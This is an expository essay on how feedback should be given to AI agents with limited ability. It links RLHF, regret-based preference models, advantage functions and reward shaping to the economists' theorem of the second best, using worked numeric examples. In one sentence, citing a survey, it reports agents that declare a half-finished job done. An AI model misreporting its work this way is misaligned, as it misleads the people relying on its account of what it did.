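# When the best feedback for a limited AI differs from feedback for an ideal one

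## How feedback trains an AI, and where its limits come in

Many AI systems learn from feedback. A labeler, which can be a person or another model, judges what the system did, and training makes behaviour that was judged good more likely. The labeler needs a standard of good behaviour, and the natural one is what a flawless agent would do. But real agents make mistakes, misremember and run out of time, so an action that works well for a flawless agent can go badly for one that cannot carry it through. The labeler therefore has to decide whether to hold the agent to the flawless standard or make allowances for its limits.

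A small example contains most of the difficulty. An agent can take a safe action, worth 0, and stop there. Or it can take a risky action, which pays nothing in itself but leads to a follow-up choice worth +10 if the agent gets it right and −10 if it gets it wrong. An ideal agent always gets it right, so it should take the risk and collect 10. Now suppose the agent gets the follow-up wrong 60% of the time. The risk then brings 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2 on average, and the agent does better to play safe. For an error rate p the average is 10 − 20p, so the gamble pays only if the agent errs less than half the time. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, use a gamble of the same shape to show how a labeler's mistaken picture of an agent can lead to a worse agent. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

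### The basic terms

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and reward, supplies the vocabulary. A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat whose whole policy is to switch the heater on below 70°F. A language model's policy is a large neural network that turns the text so far into probabilities for what comes next. A reward r is the number that the agent receives after a step, and the return is the sum of rewards over a whole course of action, often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

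return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In the gamble γ is 1, so a reward counts the same whenever it arrives.

The value of a situation, Vπ(s), is the return that an agent can expect from there if it follows policy π. (In discussions of AI alignment, as Lambert points out, "value" can also mean a moral principle. Here it is only ever a forecast of reward.) Qπ(s, a) is the same forecast for an agent that first takes action a and follows π from then on. The advantage is the difference between them:

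Aπ(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s)

The advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in the same situation. A star marks the ideal policy, π⋆, and everything computed from it.

At the start of the gamble, V⋆ is 10. The risky action keeps all of that value, so its ideal advantage is 0, while the safe action gives up 10 and has an ideal advantage of −10. If the limited agent currently gambles, its value at the start is −2. Switching to the safe action would bring it 0, so for this agent the safe action has an advantage of +2. The rewards are the same in both calculations, and the advantages differ only because a different agent makes the follow-up choice.

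### Four kinds of feedback

A demonstration is an example of behaviour to copy. Developers of language models usually start with demonstrations, training the model to reproduce good answers piece by piece. In the gamble, an expert would demonstrate the risky action and then the right follow-up. This would not show what happens to a learner that copies the risky action but gets the follow-up wrong. A demonstration also implies only that one course of action is at least as good as the others from the same starting point, whereas comparisons can rank any two courses. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons therefore leave strictly less doubt about the underlying reward.

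In a comparison, the labeler picks the better of two pieces of behaviour. According to *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), the method is popular because researchers assume people find this easier than giving an absolute score.

An outcome score grades the final result, such as whether a program passes its tests or an answer matches the known solution. A common way to train on such scores is to have the agent attempt the same task many times and credit each attempt by how far it scores above or below the group's average. Suppose the limited agent makes ten attempts at the gamble, five safe and five risky, and the risky ones produce two wins and three losses, as its error rate predicts. The average score is −1. Each safe attempt beats that average by 1, so training makes the safe action more likely. The two wins are each 11 above the average and the three losses are each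 9 below it, for a total of −5, so training makes the risky action less likely. This method accounts for the agent's unreliability without anyone having to estimate it.

A step score grades a single step. In language-model training, the usual marks are +1 for a correct step, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for a mistake. Lambert notes that these marks show whether the step itself is correct, not necessarily whether the model is on the right path. This distinction matters in the gamble. A labeler who asks whether the risky action is correct gives it +1 for every agent, but one who asks whether the agent is now likely to succeed cannot answer without knowing the agent.

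*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, treats step scores as a form of credit assignment, which means dividing the final reward among the steps that led to it. Several methods work out the division from the outcomes of the agent's own attempts. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) describes an alternative, in which a general-purpose model judges the step directly and training adds its score to the advantage. The outcomes of the agent's attempts already reflect its habitual errors, but a direct score reflects them only if the judge model takes them into account.

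Developers still have a strong reason to want step scores. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on AI agents and long tasks, found that in both training and evaluation, a single pass or fail gives less information as the task gets longer, so researchers replace it with denser signals.

### What a comparison expresses

Comparisons need some machinery before they can train anything. The usual method, as Lambert sets it out, begins with a reward model, which is a language model adapted to output a single score for a piece of text. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into the probability that a labeler picks A over B:

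P(A over B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

An answer that scores 2 points higher than another has a predicted 88% chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the scores to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected) over all the pairs. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. The policy then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

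All of this rests on a guess about what labelers mean when they choose. The commonest guess is partial return: people favour whichever segment of behaviour collected more reward within the segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed regret instead, the amount by which a segment's actions fall short of ideal ones:

regret = sum over the steps of [V⋆(s) − Q⋆(s, a)] = −(sum of ideal advantages)

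Their simplest illustration compares two short segments from a task that deducts 1 point per step. One contains only the best moves and the other only bad ones. Both have a partial return of −2, but the best moves have lower regret. Regret also ignores luck, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a poor decision even if the ticket wins and the partial return is good.

When Knox and colleagues collected real preferences in a simple grid world, regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did, and the reward functions learned with the regret model tended to produce better policies. This is decent evidence, though it comes from a small task with no chance events. The regret model also assumes that labelers can recognise ideal behaviour, which Knox and colleagues acknowledge holds less well when labelers lack expertise.

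Suppose a labeler watches only the first move of the gamble. Neither the safe nor the risky action has paid anything yet, so partial return predicts a coin flip. Regret predicts that the labeler picks the risky action with probability σ(10), about 99.995%, whichever agent is in training. (Dandekar and colleagues' belief-based model, which a later section takes up, puts the labeler's expectation of the actual agent in place of the ideal.)

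When a labeler compares whole attempts, the return and regret accounts always agree if both attempts start in the same place and run to the end, and if chance plays no part in the outcomes of actions. For example, a lost gamble has a return of −10 and a regret of 20, while playing safe has a return of 0 and a regret of 10, so playing safe is better by 10 on both measures. Under regret, however, all 20 points come from the wrong follow-up and none from the decision to gamble.

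Whether that does damage depends on how training uses the numbers. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when people choose by regret but the training method assumes they choose by partial return. The method then learns the ideal advantage and uses it as a reward. If the estimate is exact, this error leaves the same policies optimal, but they recommend simply taking whichever action has the highest ideal advantage and skipping the further training.

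The ranking of the two methods reverses for the limited agent. If it takes the action with the highest ideal advantage, it gambles, since 0 beats −10, and loses 2 on average. If it instead treats ideal advantages as rewards and adds them up over the whole attempt, the safe action totals −10 and the gamble totals 0 + 0.6 × (−20) = −12, so it correctly plays safe. In this example, judgements that assume an ideal agent do no harm as long as training also counts the bad marks the agent receives later and the marks are the right size. With marks of +1 for a correct step and −1 for a mistake, the gamble totals 1 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.8 and the safe action −1, so the limited agent still gambles.

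Much of today's language-model training avoids this question because it treats a complete answer as a single action with nothing after it. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) observe that the accounts of preference barely differ in that setting, but expect the differences to matter for longer tasks. Models also have trouble following through on their own actions in longer tasks. Chen and colleagues describe agents that lose track of an earlier decision, declare a half-finished job done or drift away from the goal.

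### Where the limits come from

An agent might get the follow-up wrong 60% of the time for different reasons. Its network may be too small to hold the right rule. It may lack a fact it needs to choose correctly, or plan too few steps ahead to see the trap. A robot may choose correctly and then miss because its motors don't do exactly what the policy commands. Training may have used too little data or noisy data, or stopped too soon. The penalty for drifting from the starting model can also limit a policy, and Dandekar and colleagues count such restraints on learning among the things that cap performance, along with weak networks and noisy motors.

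AI theorists took up the gap between ideal and feasible behaviour long before anyone trained chatbots. In 1995 Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, objected to perfect rationality as a goal for the field, on the ground that no real machine can meet it. A program that searches a game of chess to the very end would find the best move, but its clock would run out first. They proposed bounded optimality as the goal. Perfect rationality picks the best of all conceivable behaviours; bounded optimality picks the best program among those that a given machine can run. In symbols, with V the expected performance of a program l on machine M in environments E:

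best program = the l that maximises V(l, M, E), over all l that M can run

A time limit can make a lower-quality decision rule the better choice. Suppose three rules have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds to run. If the deadline is 6 seconds, the bounded-optimal program uses the second rule, because the third, though higher in quality, would finish a second too late.

Bounded optimality concerns what an agent can represent and run. Russell and Subramanian treat what training can find as a separate matter. A learned program may fall short of the best one for its machine because learning produced inferior rules or misjudged how good the rules were. Dandekar and colleagues' benchmark is the best policy that training could produce from any labelling of a fixed set of comparisons. This policy can therefore be worse than the best one the machine could run, which can in turn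 be worse than the ideal.

Small networks, slow computation and imprecise motors restrict what the agent can represent or carry out, while scarce data and short training restrict what it learns. Missing knowledge can be either kind of limit, since a model may have room for a fact that was never in its training data. The best feedback in the gamble depends on which kind of limit causes the 60% error rate. If the cause is a worn gripper, no feedback will lower the error rate, and playing safe is the best the agent can do. If the cause is lack of practice, more training may bring the error rate below a half and make the risk worth taking. Feedback that steers the agent to the safe option in the meantime also deprives it of that practice.

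Labelers can give feedback to a limited agent in three broad ways. They can judge every action against ideal behaviour and rely on training to bring the agent as close to that ideal as it can get. They can fit the feedback to the agent, marking the safe action as better whenever that agent would do worse by taking the risk. Or they can score only the outcomes of the agent's attempts and let it learn from its own successes and failures which risks are worth taking.

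## The economists' theorem of the second best, and what it suggests about feedback

Welfare economists once faced a similar choice. They knew what conditions a perfectly efficient economy would meet, and that no real economy met them all. In 1956, "The General Theory of Second Best", by Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster, showed that the usual advice, to meet as many of the conditions as possible, could fail. Under that advice, a government that could not break up a steel monopoly should at least get the price of coal right. According to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008), this was apparently the conventional wisdom until the paper was published.

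Their theorem concerns an economy in which some obstacle rules out one of the conditions for efficiency. The other conditions, they wrote, "although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable". Reaching the second best, the best result still available, may mean breaking conditions that the economy could meet.

Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, illustrates the theorem with a cook who plans a chocolate cake and then finds there is no chocolate. The cook should make something else or go to a bakery rather than follow the rest of the recipe. This example makes the theorem look more obvious than it is, because nobody expects a chocolate cake without chocolate to be nearly as good as the real thing. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, points out that Lipsey and Lancaster assumed that small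 changes make only small differences to value. The theorem shows that getting as close to the ideal as possible can be a mistake even under this assumption, which makes that approach seem sensible.

### Deriving the theorem

Suppose an agent has three hours to plan, write and check a document. Let x, y and z be the hours it spends on each stage, and let the document's value be the product xyz, so that skipping any stage makes the document worthless. The ideal is one hour per stage, which gives a value of 1.

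Now suppose the agent has a habit that nobody can break: it always checks for twice as long as it plans. It can no longer spend the ideal one hour on each stage, but it can still spend equal time on writing and checking, as the ideal does. To do so, it would plan for 0.6 hours and write and check for 1.2 hours each, for a value of 0.864. It does better to plan for 0.67 hours, write for 1 and check for 1.33, for a value of 0.889. The agent should therefore give up equal time for writing and checking, even though it could keep it.

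Like the document example, the general derivation has variables (now n of them), an objective F to maximise, and a constraint G = 0 that makes the variables compete for something limited. In the document example, F is xyz and G is x + y + z − 3. In the economic reading, the variables are quantities of goods, F is social welfare and G describes what the economy can produce. The algebra below follows Wiens. In *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, Lipsey (2007) admits that the 1956 version contained an embarrassing number of slips, which he corrected in a reprint.

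Write Fᵢ for the rate at which F rises with a small increase in variable i, and Gᵢ likewise. The standard method for such problems combines the objective and the constraint into one expression, F − λG, and sets its rate of change to zero for every variable:

Fᵢ − λGᵢ = 0

Dividing the condition for variable i by the condition for variable n removes λ:

Fᵢ / Fₙ = Gᵢ / Gₙ

The left side is the rate at which small amounts of one variable can replace the other without changing the total value. The right side is the rate at which the constraint allows the exchange. If the two rates differed, some small exchange would raise the total value. In the document example, an hour spent on any activity uses one hour of the agent's available time, so every Gᵢ is 1, and the last minute of each activity has to be equally valuable.

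Lipsey and Lancaster then break the condition for one pair of variables:

F₁ / Fₙ = k × G₁ / Gₙ, with k different from 1

This becomes a second constraint, with its own multiplier μ, and λ gives way to a new multiplier β. The expression to maximise is now

F − βG − μ(F₁/Fₙ − kG₁/Gₙ)

and the condition for every variable picks up an extra term:

Fᵢ − βGᵢ − μHᵢ = 0

Here Hᵢ is the rate at which a change in variable i shifts the broken condition. Written out, it is

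Hᵢ = (FₙF₁ᵢ − F₁Fₙᵢ) / Fₙ² − k(GₙG₁ᵢ − G₁Gₙᵢ) / Gₙ²

where F₁ᵢ is the rate at which F₁ itself changes as variable i increases. Dividing by the condition for variable n, as before, gives

Fᵢ / Fₙ = (Gᵢ / Gₙ) × [1 + μHᵢ/(βGᵢ)] / [1 + μHₙ/(βGₙ)]

The old condition survives for a pair only if the two square brackets are equal. Since μ is not zero while the obstacle has any effect, this requires Hᵢ/Gᵢ to equal Hₙ/Gₙ, which would usually be a coincidence. (The main exception is a separable problem, one whose parts do not interact, and a later section takes it up.)

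In the document example, k is 2 and the solution has μ/β = −1/6. H is 0 for writing time, which does not enter the fixed ratio between checking and planning, and 1.5 for checking time, which does. The brackets then give 1 / (1 − 1.5/6) = 4/3, so at the second best a minute of writing adds a third more value than a minute of checking. Moving time from checking to writing still would not help, because the agent's habit also removes a minute of planning for every two minutes taken from checking, and the lost planning cancels the gain.

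The right correction can go in either direction. Lipsey recalls a case from the original article, in which a small country makes one good for itself and imports two others. Suppose one import is ink, and it carries a fixed tariff, so people buy too little ink and too much of the home product. If people use the other import with ink, as they do printers, the country should subsidise it, because cheaper printers raise ink sales. If people use the other import with the home product, its tariff should be even higher than the one on ink. If the other import is a substitute for both, its best tariff is between zero and the tariff on ink. Free trade in the other import would be best without the ink tariff, but it is not best in any of these three cases.

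### A polluting monopolist

In 1969 the economist James Buchanan applied this kind of reasoning to pollution. The textbook remedy is a tax equal to the damage, so that the polluter bears the full cost of its production. According to *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics* (Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan, 2013), Buchanan argued that governments should use the full tax only in "situations of competition". A monopolist already produces too little to keep its price high, and the tax makes it produce even less.

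Suppose that buyers will take q units at a price of 10 − q. Each unit costs 2 to make and does 2 worth of damage to other people. Welfare is what the units are worth to buyers, less the production cost and the damage. Any tax is a transfer between the firm and the government, so it drops out:

welfare = (10q − q²/2) − 2q − 2q = 6q − q²/2

This is highest at an output of 6, where welfare is 18.

Without a tax, the monopolist's profit is (10 − q)q − 2q = 8q − q², which peaks at an output of 4. Welfare is then 16. A tax of 2 per unit makes the monopolist pay for all the damage it does, as it would in an ideal economy. Its profit becomes 6q − q², which peaks at an output of 3, and welfare falls to 13.5.

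With competition, the same tax works as in the standard textbook case. Competing firms expand until the price covers only their own costs, so without the tax they make 8 units, which is too many, and welfare is 16. The tax cuts output to 6 and raises welfare to 18. The monopolist's underproduction had offset some of the overproduction that comes from ignoring pollution, and the tax corrected only the overproduction.

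The tax can lower welfare even when several firms compete. In the standard model of rival firms that each decide how much to produce, N equal firms together produce N/(N + 1) of the competitive output. With these numbers, the tax lowers welfare if there are five or fewer firms, leaves it unchanged if there are six, and raises it if there are seven or more.

Whether the tax helps also depends on the size of the damage. Oates and Strassmann replied to Buchanan in 1984 that in practice the gains from taxing pollution would probably be much larger than the losses from monopoly. In the example, if the damage were 6 per unit instead of 2, the untaxed monopolist would still make 4 units and welfare would be 0. The full tax would cut output to 1 unit and raise welfare to 1.5. For this demand and production cost, the full tax helps once the damage exceeds about 5.3 per unit.

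Fowlie and colleagues investigated which effect is larger in the American cement industry, where a few firms supply each regional market. They fitted a model of how firms open, close and expand plants to 25 years of data, then used it to simulate four ways of pricing carbon. Microeconomic Insights' summary of the published study, *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?*, reports that all four policies lowered welfare when the carbon price equalled the damage from each ton of carbon and that damage was under $40. At $30 a ton, making firms buy a permit for every ton they emitted reduced welfare by $18 billion. Part of the loss came from market power, and part from foreign cement, whose makers also pollute but do not pay the carbon price.

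If a ton of carbon does $45 of damage, the best tax in the model is $15 in inland markets, where few imports arrive, and $5 on the coast, where imports compete. Adding a tax on the carbon in imports raises the best coastal tax to $25. These figures come from simulations, but they are stronger evidence than an invented demand curve, and they show the best policy moving towards the textbook tax of $45 as a distortion disappears.

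### Beyond economics

The derivation does not depend on markets, as Lipsey and Lancaster noted in a footnote. Wiens starts from this point. He argues that using the theorem in a new field requires finding counterparts there for each part of the mathematics: variables that trade off against one another, an objective that combines them, and a constraint that rules out the ideal balance between two of them.

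Wiens applies the theorem to political philosophy. He imagines rating societies by freedom f, equality e and security s, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A society's overall value is the product efs, and the constraint f + e²s² = 1 prevents it from having all three in full. His ideal society has a freedom of about 0.67, and equality and security of about 0.76 each. He then supposes that the society must have twice as much freedom relative to security as the ideal formula prescribes. The best societies still possible have a freedom of 0.8, and all of them also depart from the ideal formula's balance between freedom and equality.

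This illustration is weaker than it looks because its two ideal formulas are equivalent. The formula for freedom and security is f/s = 2se², and the one for freedom and equality is f/e = 2es². Both reduce to f = 2e²s², so a society that breaks one also breaks the other. It therefore cannot do worse by keeping the second balance after losing the first. The general derivation does not depend on these formulas, however, and the agent with the checking habit can keep one ideal condition after breaking another and do worse as a result.

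Wiens's account of which obstacles cause the trouble is more useful for thinking about limited agents. Wiens shows that the surprising result needs an obstacle that upsets the balance between two variables, although political theorists often assume that any departure from ideal conditions is enough. A limit on how much of one variable is available leaves the ideal balance among the others intact. Suppose that the agent writing the document has no odd habit but cannot plan usefully for more than half an hour. It should divide the remaining two and a half hours equally between writing and checking, as the ideal rule requires. A change in costs also leaves the ideal balance intact. If the agent writes at half the normal speed, it should still spend an hour on each stage and accept that it will write less.

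Wiens suggests that the theorem might apply to scientific theory choice, rules for imperfect reasoners and the performance of algorithms, but leaves that work to others. *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be* does some of it, arguing that second-best problems can arise in Bayesian reasoning, which uses probabilities to update beliefs, and in the division of intellectual labour. Extending the theorem to feedback for AI is a further step, and for now it is an analogy rather than a derived result.

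### From economies to feedback

When the theorem is applied to feedback, the variables are the agent's choices, which a labeler judges one at a time, and the objective is the return. The broken condition is a choice the agent cannot make well. Ideal-based feedback then resembles the old piecemeal policy, because it rewards each choice that matches a flawless agent's, whether or not the agent can match the flawless agent's other choices.

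The safe-or-risky example fits this pattern. Suppose the agent starts out timid and clumsy. It always plays safe, for a return of 0, and if it did gamble, it would get the follow-up wrong 60% of the time. A labeler who corrects only the timidity lowers the return to −2. Correcting only the clumsiness changes nothing, because the agent never reaches the follow-up. Correcting both raises the return to +10. The polluting industry follows the same pattern, with the tax corresponding to boldness and competition to skill.

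| What changes | Welfare in the polluting industry | Return of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 0 |
| Only the tax, or only boldness | 13.5 | −2 |
| Only competition, or only skill | 16 | 0 |
| Both | 18 | +10 |

Multiplying the gamble's average return, 10 − 20p for an error rate of p, by the probability b that the agent takes the risk makes the interaction visible:

return = b × (10 − 20p)

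A little more boldness changes the return at a rate of 10 − 20p, which is +10 for a flawless agent and −2 for the clumsy one. Grading the clumsy agent's first choice by the flawless standard therefore does harm, except in the case described earlier, where training also counts the later mistakes in full.

Lowering the error rate raises the return at a rate of 20b, which is zero for an agent that never gambles. For an agent that starts out timid and clumsy, a small improvement in boldness therefore lowers the return and a small improvement in skill has no effect, even though large improvements in both would raise the return by 10.

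### Where the comparison is loose

The theorem deals with smooth trade-offs. The cement figures fit this reasonably well, since the best carbon price rises from $5 to $25 when a tax on imports removes one of the distortions. The agent's best choice instead flips at the break-even error rate of one half, so the agent should behave the same way at an error rate of 55% as at 95%, and the opposite way at 45%. If capability limits usually work this way, it would be wrong to conclude from the economics that feedback should shift gradually from cautious to ambitious as an agent improves.

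The proof's method, which sets rates of change to zero, also fails when there are sudden jumps of this kind. It finds the top of a smooth hill but can miss the best point when the options are separate or there are several peaks. The encyclopedia entry *Theory of Second Best* warns that the resulting conditions may identify a point that is not the optimum, and Lipsey lists entry costs, product development and advertising among the many real expenses that a firm must either pay in full or avoid. For the gamble, the only reliable method is to calculate each option's return and compare them, which is easy with two options and much harder with a long task.

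Strictly speaking, a 60% error rate also falls outside the theorem, because it limits how well the agent does one thing, like the half-hour limit on planning, rather than fixing a ratio between two things. By Wiens's account, such a limit should leave the ideal rules for everything else in place, and in one sense it does. The flawless agent and the clumsy one should both follow the rule "take the risk if doing so gives a better result on average." The rule gives them different answers, and a labeler goes wrong by copying the flawless agent's answer instead of applying the rule. The gamble can therefore be explained without the full theorem, by the simpler fact that the value of one choice depends on how well the agent makes another.

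Schwarz argues in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* that Lipsey and Lancaster did not prove that it is generally wrong to approach an ideal, since their conclusion concerns the ratios between quantities and not the quantities themselves. But even apart from the theorem, moving a single quantity closer to its ideal value can make things worse. If the ideal value is 7 and only values below 6 are possible, the best possible value might still be 2.

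Schwarz suggests that closeness to the ideal may be a good guide after all, if we measure it in things that are valuable for their own sake. In reinforcement learning, that means return. The agent that gambles clumsily makes the same first move as the flawless agent but earns 12 less in return, while the agent that plays safe makes a different first move and earns only 10 less. On this view, the labeler's mistake is to measure closeness in actions rather than return.

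Some agents may come closer to meeting the theorem's conditions. Schwarz notes that the proof seems to require variables that compete with one another, as work and walking compete for the hours in a day. The gamble has no competing variables, but a language model with a limited amount of text for reasoning has to divide it between planning and checking. Behaviours can also be linked within a network. If a small network cannot distinguish two situations, it has to act the same way in both, and a mark that improves its behaviour in one will change its behaviour in the other. The right mark for one behaviour then depends on side effects elsewhere, much as the best tariff on printers depends on ink sales. Only experiments could settle whether such links are common or strong enough to matter in large models.

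Even where the theorem applies, it contains no instructions for labelers. Lipsey (2017), in *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules*, describes it as a purely negative result about what not to do. It does not justify a government in doing nothing until it has calculated the best policy for the whole economy, and Lipsey says he and Lancaster never meant it to. A labeler who accepts the analogy has a reason to doubt that ideal-based feedback will always help a limited agent. But this doubt is not a reason to prefer fitted feedback to outcome scores, and a labeler who tries to fit feedback to the agent may misjudge it and do worse than one who marked the ideal.

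Finally, the theorem takes the obstacle as given. Lipsey quotes another economist who doubted that any imperfection would last long enough to justify adjusting a whole system to it, and the same doubt applies to an agent that errs for lack of practice. Policy can also make an obstacle worse. When Fowlie and colleagues held the number and size of cement plants fixed, a carbon price of $21 a ton had only a small effect on welfare. When they let firms close plants or stop investing, requiring firms to buy permits reduced welfare by more than $1 billion, because the remaining firms had even more power over prices.

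Feedback changes an agent's limits in the same way, for better or worse. If the marks push the clumsy agent to gamble, it loses an average of 2 per attempt while it practises. If practice brings its error rate down to 20%, each gamble will gain an average of 6, enough to make up for three earlier attempts. If the error rate stays at 60%, the agent will keep losing for as long as it gambles.

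## The case for labelling ideal behaviour

The economists' theorem gives a labeller a reason to doubt ideal-based feedback, but an equally general result in reinforcement learning supports it. Marks that describe a flawless agent can rank flawed agents correctly, as long as training adds them up over everything the agent does. This is why playing safe correctly came out ahead for the clumsy agent in the safe-or-risky example, with a total of −10 against −12 for gambling. A short proof shows that the same holds in any task.

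### Why ideal marks can rank limited agents

An ideal advantage compares two forecasts that both assume flawless play: one from just after the action and one from just before it. If s′ is the situation that follows the action, then on average

A⋆(s, a) = r + γV⋆(s′) − V⋆(s)

Now add up the ideal advantages over a whole attempt, discounting later steps in the usual way. Each step ends where the next one begins, so the +γV⋆(s′) from one step cancels the −V⋆(s) from the next. Only the rewards and the very first forecast remain. (V⋆ is 0 at the end of the task, because there is nothing left to collect.) Averaged over the attempts that a policy π produces from a starting point s₀, this gives

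average of [A⋆(s₀, a₀) + γA⋆(s₁, a₁) + γ²A⋆(s₂, a₂) + …] = Vπ(s₀) − V⋆(s₀)

The left side is the policy's total of ideal marks, and the right side is its return minus the ideal return. The ideal return is the same for every policy that starts from s₀, so the policy with the highest total also has the highest return. The derivation holds for any policy π, good or bad. For the clumsy gambler, the right side is −2 − 10 = −12.

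This is a special case of the performance difference lemma, which compares any two policies. *Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (Sun, 2021) gives a short proof and credits the lemma to *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002).

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, apply the lemma to learning itself. Their ideal is a learner that explores as well as possible given what it knows at the start. In one example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed it can safely eat, next to a bush that has only a 10% chance of being a better source of food. If the caterpillar cares enough about the future, it should visit the bush, since it can always come back. By this standard, an agent could earn full marks for a gamble that loses points on average, if what it learns is worth more than the loss.

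The identity holds only under certain conditions, and each of them can fail in the gamble. One condition is that the marks are the right size. A wrong follow-up has a true value of −20. Because the clumsy agent makes that mistake 60% of the time, the mark must be below −16.7 for the gamble to total less than −10. A labeler who spots the mistake but marks it −15 raises the gamble's total to −9, and the agent learns to take the risk.

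The labeler must also mark the agent's own follow-ups to the end. The gamble totals 0 if the labeler marks only the opening move or marks an expert's continuation instead of the agent's.

Finally, the attempts must start from situations the agent will face. A flawless policy is best from every starting point, but Kakade and Langford warn that the best policy in a restricted class for one mix of starting points may do badly on another. Suppose an agent cannot tell easy gambles from hard ones, so it must take all of them or none. It errs on 20% of the easy ones, for an average return of 6, and on 90% of the hard ones, for an average of −8. If 30% of the gambles are hard, taking them all returns 1.8 on average. If 60% are hard, it returns −2.4. Even perfect feedback would therefore teach this agent the wrong habit if its practice tasks had a different mix from the gambles it later faces.

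### Extra rewards that leave the ranking alone

The same cancellation explains a standard technique called reward shaping, in which designers add rewards along the way to speed up learning. Carelessly chosen rewards can teach the wrong behaviour. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

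Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every situation a number Φ, called its potential, and adds to each step's reward

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward by moving to a situation with a higher potential and loses the same amount when it leaves. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, works through a simplified bicycle task. Each step has a reward of −1, and the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so the agent can earn 1 per round trip indefinitely by riding back and forth. With potentials, the step back also loses the 3 that the step forward gained, so the round trip has a total reward of −2, as it did before the shaping.

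Over a whole attempt, the added rewards sum to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. As Klassen points out, this holds for every policy, not only the best one. Shaping therefore changes every policy's value by the same amount from a given start, so a limited policy that was better than another before shaping is still better afterwards. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the rewards, no other kind of change is safe without further assumptions about the task.

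Using the ideal value V⋆ as the potential turns each step's average reward into r + γV⋆(s′) − V⋆(s), which is the ideal advantage. Knox and colleagues derive this equivalence in their study of training that mistakenly treats ideal advantages as rewards. Ideal-based marks are therefore the original rewards plus a harmless shaping term, if training treats them as rewards. In the gamble, the shaping lowers every policy's return by 10 without changing the clumsy agent's own advantages. The agent's advantage for playing safe over its usual gambling is −10 − (−12) = +2, the same as with the original rewards.

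Shaping also explains what goes wrong when a labeler marks only the first step. The cancellation works only if the potential is zero at the end. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that this includes attempts that training cuts off after a fixed number of steps. An agent that takes the risky action gets an advance of 10 for reaching a promising position. If the attempt continues, the agent either earns the 10 with its follow-up or loses the advance. If the attempt stops there, the agent keeps the advance without earning it. The same problem could arise if a labeler marks a language model's early steps for their promise and the model reaches a time or length limit halfway through a long task.

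### Short-sighted agents and short training runs

An agent can create the same problem for itself by not planning far enough ahead. *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (Sun and Bagnell, 2018) studies reward shaping with an oracle (an estimate of how well things will go from each situation). A learner has to plan further ahead when the oracle is poor, but needs to plan only one step ahead when it is perfect, because the immediate reward then already contains everything that matters about the future.

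Ideal marks help a skilled agent a great deal. Without shaping, an agent that looks one step ahead sees a reward of 0 for either opening move, so it can only choose at random, which returns 5 on average. With ideal marks, it sees 0 for the risk and −10 for playing safe, so it takes the risk and gets 10. For the clumsy agent, choosing at random returns −1 on average, and following the marks returns −2. Although the oracle is perfect for the task, its marks mislead this agent because they value the follow-up at 10 when the agent can expect only −2.

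Discounting has the same effect, which grows as the discounting gets heavier. Knox and colleagues prove that when exact ideal advantages serve as the reward, the discount factor does not affect which policies are optimal. But the discount factor can change the ranking of limited policies. If training discounts the second step by γ, the clumsy agent's gamble totals −12γ and playing safe totals −10, so the gamble scores higher when γ is below about 0.83.

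The developers of early versions of ChatGPT treated each reply as a complete task, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. Knox and colleagues find this puzzling if the scores are ordinary rewards, but sensible if labellers were judging how far each reply fell short of ideal. That defence assumes the model can act ideally in later turns. If labellers give a high score to a reply that starts an ambitious plan, and the model then fails to carry it out, the first reply keeps its high score.

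Even a far-sighted agent has limited training. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one whose initial value estimates already include the potential. Shaping is thus a kind of head start, which can matter a good deal if training ends early.

Müller and Kudenko tested this on a small 25-by-25 grid, giving every agent the exact ideal value as the potential. The best moves then earn 0 and all others earn less. An agent that initially expected 0 from every move learned quickly, though its performance took much longer to settle. Agents that initially expected 1 or −1 had still not converged after 100,000 training steps. An optimistic agent has to try every move because each earns less than it expected, while a pessimistic one can settle on whichever poor move it happens to try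 first.

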